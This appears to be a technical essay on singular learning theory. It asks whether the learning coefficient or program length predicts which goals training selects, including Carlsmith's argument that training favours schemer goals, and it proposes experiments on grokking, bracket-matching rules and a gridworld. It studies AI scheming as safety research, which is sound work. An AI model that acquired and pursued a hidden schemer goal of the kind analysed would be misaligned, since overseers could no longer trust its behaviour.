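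Suppose the network also needs the concept for some other task in training. That task adds a term ‖v − v*‖² to the loss, and the k weights have to be right whether or not the output uses h. Then λ is (k + 1)/2 for the concept, for the substitute and for every mixture of them. The advantage of 10^27 disappears, and λ does not predict which one the network will use.

This calculation does not depend on which signal is the human-like one. A substitute such as "what a human rater would believe" might need a detailed model of the rater's mistakes. If the network already had the intended concept but had to build that model specially for the substitute, the intended concept would have the lower λ.

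Large pretrained models may often already have both. Furman reports that networks with different architectures, trained on the same images, often develop representations that a simple linear transformation can map onto each other. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland treats this as a sign that data matter more than architecture in determining what a network learns. If so, every network that fits the data well may need many of the same concepts. These need not be human concepts, although Furman notes that the early filters of vision networks closely resemble the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

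The talk also compares the learning coefficient, λ, to a program's length, the number of bits needed to specify what the network has learned. In this model, the comparison works while the network has to build the concept specially, but once both signals are available, λ does not include the bits needed to choose between them.

### The four premises with λ

With λ as the measure of simplicity, the argument becomes:

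1. Many goals make the same predictions on the training distribution, or lead to the same optimal policies there.
2. Among solutions that fit equally well, training prefers regions with a lower λ.
3. The simplicity of a goal is the λ of the region of weights that have it.
4. The region for goal A has a lower λ than the region for goal B.

So training favours A.

A theorem now supports premise 2, but *Math for AI safety* notes that it applies only to a Bayesian learner. The premise remains a hypothesis for gradient descent. Even in the gate model, where gradient descent's preference is in the predicted direction, its strength is quite different from the Bayesian learner's.

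Premise 3 is incomplete without a definition of the region, and the choice of definition can change the answer. For the gate, a definition by behaviour gives one region with λ = 1/2, while a definition by mechanism gives two regions with different values of λ.

The argument stops at premise 4. Carlsmith's schemer differs from the intended model partly in which concept its motivation points to, and both models already have the concepts in question. If pointing to a concept is like choosing one of the 1,000 equal inputs, λ is the same for every choice, and the schemer loses the advantage of up to 50 bits that a simpler goal would give it under a program-length prior.

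The number of possible schemer goals still matters, but only through the constant term, because adding more goals with the same λ doesn't lower the λ of the combined region. If 2^50 schemer goals each filled as much volume as the one intended goal, they would together have an advantage of about 35 nats. With n = 1 million samples, each extra constraint on the weights reduces that advantage by half of log n, or about 6.9 nats, so a schemer whose extra reasoning needed more than about five precisely set weights of its own would be less probable than the intended model. If it could reuse planning machinery that the intended model also needs, the number of goals would make it more probable. Nobody yet knows which case holds for a real network, so premise 4 has no support in either direction.

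## Experiments that could tell the two measures apart

In many experiments on λ, program length would give the same ranking. In the Pythia experiment, for example, checkpoints with a higher estimated λ were also harder to compress. To separate the two measures, an experiment needs solutions that they rank differently, or a change that affects only one of them.

### Memorising sums and learning the rule

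Much of the work on λ in trained networks uses addition modulo a prime p. A network may memorise its training data first and learn the rule only much later, as in the experiment with sums modulo 113. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob showed in 2023 that the estimated LLC grows linearly with p in networks that have learned the rule and roughly as p² in networks that have memorised a random table, according to *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). Vaintrob writes in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the estimates track the description length of the learned algorithm.

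Program length gives the same ranking as the LLC. A table of p² arbitrary entries takes about p² log₂ p bits, while a program for the rule needs only a few fixed instructions and about log₂ p bits to state p. Doubling p adds one bit to the program for the rule but doubles its LLC. This difference can't show which measure training follows, because p is fixed during training.

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC during grokking in 100 networks trained for p = 53, each with 1,024 hidden units that square their input. They estimated the LLC from training data alone. The estimate peaked after the networks had memorised the sums, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose. It kept falling for a while after accuracy had levelled off, even though the trace of the Hessian had begun to rise.

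The paper's formulas for λ don't explain this fall. With K hidden units, they put λ between p(2p−1)/2 and pK/2 for a memorising network and at K(3p−1)/2 for one that has learned the rule. For these networks, that gives about 2,800 to 27,100 for memorising and about 80,900 for the rule, so the formulas predict a rise. Cullen and colleagues note that the value for the rule would be lower if the network effectively used fewer units. It would be below the whole memorising range only if the network used at most 35 of its 1,024 units. But the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of units, which suggests that the networks used most of them. The memorising formula also treats the first layer of weights as fixed, so the two formulas don't count the same weights.

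A description-length account predicts the same rise and fall. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) simplified the weights of networks as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell when they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties or noise that limit how much the weights can store) kept a large compressed size and never generalised. The pattern was the same for several limits on the change in loss, but each experiment used only three to six seeds. DeMoss and colleagues' own regularisation method pushes networks towards compressible weights, so it may have directly caused part of the fall.

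Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs for p = 53, 168 grokked. The paper borrows a formula from chemistry in which the waiting time depends exponentially on an energy difference. A plot of the logarithm of the waiting time against the change in free energy had a negative slope and a low R². Lakkapragada counts the slope as support, but with a positive temperature the formula as printed gives a positive slope. In chemistry, the waiting time also depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which Lakkapragada didn't estimate. A second experiment, on 60 small networks like the one with the pentagon and hexagon, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

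The same paper mentions a case in which memorising was simpler as measured by the LLC. On a task with sine waves, a wide network that memorised had a lower LLC than a generalising linear model built from sines and cosines. The linear model would probably be the shorter program. But the two solutions came from different architectures, so training doesn't select between them.

### Two rules for matching brackets

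The experiment in *Patterning* comes closer to the argument about goals, because it compares two rules that fit the training data equally well. Small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore learn either of two rules:

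- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nested accepts only correctly nested sequences.

The omitted sequences show which rule a network has learned, because Equal-Count gets all of them wrong and Nested gets all of them right. With the original data, 100 networks had an average accuracy of 0.310 on these sequences, and most had learned Equal-Count.

The researchers then looked for training examples that would change the LLC of one rule more than the other. They used susceptibilities, which measure how much a solution's estimated LLC changes when an example gets slightly more weight. They used measurements on 30 networks to pick out two kinds of sequence, then generated more of each. Both rules reject both kinds, so neither rule fits the extra examples better than the other.

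| Training data | Intended change | Measured change in the LLC | Average accuracy of 100 new networks on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are nested except for two extra closing brackets | raise the LLC of Nested | rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More sequences with almost equal counts | raise the LLC of Equal-Count | fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

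With the extra almost-nested sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost-equal sequences had the wrong effect on the LLC of Equal-Count, but they lowered the LLC of Nested relative to it, and more networks learned Nested. In both cases, more networks learned the rule whose measured LLC had fallen relative to the other's.

A fixed prior over programs explains the original majority but not the changes. Equal-Count needs a counter that ends at zero. Nested needs the same counter and a check that it never drops below zero, so its program is slightly longer. Neither program changes when some sequences become more common, and both rules still fit all the data. An account based on how well partly trained networks compress the data might predict a shift, because the new examples change which errors add most to the loss during training.

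The result isn't clear support for λ either, because making existing kinds of example more common shouldn't change λ. If a solution fits every example, the excess loss near it can't be negative on any kind of example. Making some kinds up to ten times as common therefore multiplies the total excess loss by at most ten, which changes the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent λ.

The estimated LLC can change even when λ does not. Suppose an error in one weight matters only for a rare kind of sequence, and the excess loss is 0.01w². If the sequence becomes ten times as common, the excess loss becomes 0.1w². The weight contributes 1/2 to λ in both cases, but with Cullen and colleagues' sampler settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 5), its contribution to the estimate rises from about 0.05 to 0.27. The free energy rises by ½ log 10, or about 1.15 nats, at every n. Three such weights would reduce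 a rule's share from 31% to about 1%. So the experiment is better evidence that training responds to volume at a finite tolerance than that it responds to λ.

The original split also doesn't seem to fit the free energy formula. If 31 of 100 networks learned Nested, the odds against it were about 2.2 to 1. With 100,000 training sequences and equal constants, those odds would correspond to a difference in λ of only 0.07. A larger difference would have left almost no networks with the less favoured rule, unless the constants or gradient descent offset it.

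### More data for the same two solutions

The measures disagree about what happens as the training set grows. Suppose two solutions fit all the data equally well and their λs differ by 1/2. Going from 10,000 to a million samples should multiply the odds in favour of the lower λ by 100^(1/2) = 10. Under a fixed program-length prior, the odds should stay the same. (A code that states the weights more precisely as n grows behaves like λ, so the test applies only to fixed programs.)

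The model with a gate and two parts has such a pair of solutions. Closing the gate gives λ = 1/2, and removing the parts gives λ = 1. If we sample weights from the posterior, a closed gate is about 110 times as probable as removed parts with 10,000 samples, and about 1,100 times as probable with a million. But gradient descent with very small steps gives odds of 2.8 to 1 however many samples there are, because the outcome depends only on the starting point.

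Constant odds in trained networks would count against λ as a guide to training, but they wouldn't support program length, since gradient descent can produce them even if program length plays no role. Odds that grow steadily would count against a fixed program-length prior. One could test whether gradient descent is responsible for constant odds by adding noise to the training steps and training long enough for the weights to move between solutions.

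The bracket task would suit a larger experiment, with 100 networks trained on 10,000 sequences and another 100 on a million, all for the same number of steps. Researchers could use the omitted sequences to count how many networks in each group learned each rule. If the odds rose from 2 to 1 to 20 to 1, the number of networks with the rarer rule would fall from about 33 to 5, an easily detected drop. If the odds started at 110 to 1 and also rose tenfold, the rarer rule would appear in about one network in 100 with the smaller dataset and one in 1,000 with the larger, so the experiment would need thousands of networks.

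Researchers could run this test now, but they could check only whether the odds grow, not whether they grow at the predicted rate, because the error in an estimated LLC is usually larger than 1/2 for a network of this size. Vaintrob also argues that the estimates don't approach a limit in the way the theory predicts, so the rate may change with n.

### Cubing a weight

Another test changes λ without changing the functions that a network can compute. Take a model with one weight b and output

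(1 − b)x₁ + bx₂ + b(1 − b)x₃

The correct output is x₁, and x₁ = x₂ throughout training. The error is then b(1 − b)x₃, so the excess loss is b²(1 − b)², up to a constant factor. The two solutions are b = 0, which outputs x₁, and b = 1, which outputs x₂. Both have λ = 1/2, and they are equally probable if the prior on b is uniform between −1/2 and 3/2.

Replacing b with u³ doesn't change which functions the model can compute. Near u = 0 the excess loss is about u⁶, so λ falls to 1/6. Near u = 1 the excess loss is about 9(u − 1)², so λ is still 1/2. The table gives the odds in favour of pursuing x₁.

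| Method | Odds with weight b | Odds with weight u, where b = u³ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 10,000 samples | 1 to 1 | 68 to 1 |
| Posterior, one million samples | 1 to 1 | 314 to 1 |
| Gradient descent from uniformly random weights | 1 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Gradient descent from the same starting functions | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The program for each function is as long as before, so a prior over programs gives the same odds in both columns. Gradient descent shifts the odds in the direction expected from λ only when u itself starts out uniformly random, and even then the effect is much weaker and doesn't grow with n. If trained networks still showed a shift when both versions started from the same functions, that would count against program length. The absence of a shift would count against λ, provided the networks had finished training.

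That condition matters because the gradient with respect to u almost vanishes near zero, so a network that is only learning slowly there could look like one that has settled on pursuing x₁. The choice of prior matters just as much, because a uniform prior on b becomes a prior proportional to u² on u, which returns the posterior odds to 1 to 1. Weight decay can also affect the outcome, because the same penalty affects the functions differently when applied to u than when applied to b.

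In a transformer, one could multiply the output of each attention head by either b or u³ and train both versions on the bracket task. This takes little enough compute to run with hundreds of seeds. But the degeneracy has to be close to exact. If fitting the data requires b = 0.01 instead of 0, using u³ instead of b makes little difference to λ log n once n is well above 10,000.

### A short algorithm against a robust one

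Error correction gives pairs of solutions that the two measures rank in opposite orders. Suppose a short algorithm uses ten weights and the loss rises quadratically in each, so λ = 5. A longer algorithm uses 15 weights, but its later layers suppress small errors, so the loss rises only as the fourth power of each weight and λ = 3.75. If the longer algorithm takes 40 more bits to describe, a program-length prior favours the short one by about a trillion to one, regardless of the number of samples. Ignoring constants, volume favours the longer one by about 100,000 to one with 10,000 samples and 30 million to one with a million.

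Researchers can already calculate or sample such odds for the noisy Turing machine. Reading a bit three times and taking a vote, instead of reading it once, makes a squared-error loss below 10⁻⁶ about 18 times as probable and a loss below 10⁻⁸ about 58 times as probable. A program-length prior penalizes the extra code for the vote by the same factor at every loss threshold.

A version with neural networks is harder, because it needs two algorithms, one short and one robust to small changes in its weights, that the same network can learn and that give identical outputs on the training data. Researchers could set the weights for each by hand and confirm that both fit equally well. They would then move each weight slightly and plot the excess loss against the size of the change, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 2 means the loss grows as the square of the change, and a slope of 4 means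 it grows as the fourth power. Next, they would train networks from random weights on increasing amounts of data and count how many learn each algorithm. It would count against a fixed program-length prior if the robust algorithm became more common as the data grew, and against λ if the short one kept its share.

The main confounder is robustness that doesn't lower λ. A counterweight that cancels 90% of an error makes the excess loss a hundred times smaller but leaves the slope at 2. SGD might favour such solutions because of its batch noise. Gradient descent might also find the short algorithm first and stay there.

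### Reweighting the data without changing the goals

The bracket experiment is already a version of this test for classification rules. A version for goals could use Elliott and colleagues' mouse-and-cheese gridworld with the cheese always in the top-left corner, so that going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. Starting the mouse in some cells more often than in others leaves both goals unchanged and equally good.

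An experimenter would first train some agents with the cheese in the corner and others with the cheese in random places, to get agents with each goal. The experimenter would then need to estimate the LLCs of both kinds using the same regret function, with the cheese always in the corner. The next step would be to change how often the mouse starts in each cell, estimate the LLCs again, and train at least 100 new agents. Moving the cheese would then show which goal each new agent has learned.

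A fixed program-length prior predicts no change in the share of agents with each goal, so a change would count against it. If the estimated LLCs moved apart but the share stayed the same or moved the other way, that would count against the estimated LLC as a guide to training. Testing λ itself would also require varying the number of episodes. Changing the probabilities of the starting cells while keeping them all positive doesn't change λ for either goal, so it should shift the log odds by an amount that doesn't grow with n. Adding starting cells that never occurred before can change λ, and if it does, the shift should grow with log n.

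New starting cells also change the gradients, so they could alter what the mouse learns first even if volume had no effect. A control group could train on an equally large change that does not alter the difference between the two LLCs. Another limitation is that if nearly all agents learn to go to the corner, only a shift towards the cheese would be visible. A pair of goals that divides the seeds more evenly, such as pursuing a colour or a shape, would make smaller shifts visible in both directions.

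Nobody appears to have run any of these four tests on learned goals. Elliott and colleagues came closest, but the policies they compared earned different rewards in training. A description-length account also predicts that training will move from a simple policy to a more complex one that earns more, so the transitions they observed don't distinguish between the two measures. The reweighting test is feasible now in the gridworld, which has only 14,520 states, few enough for researchers to calculate an agent's regret exactly.
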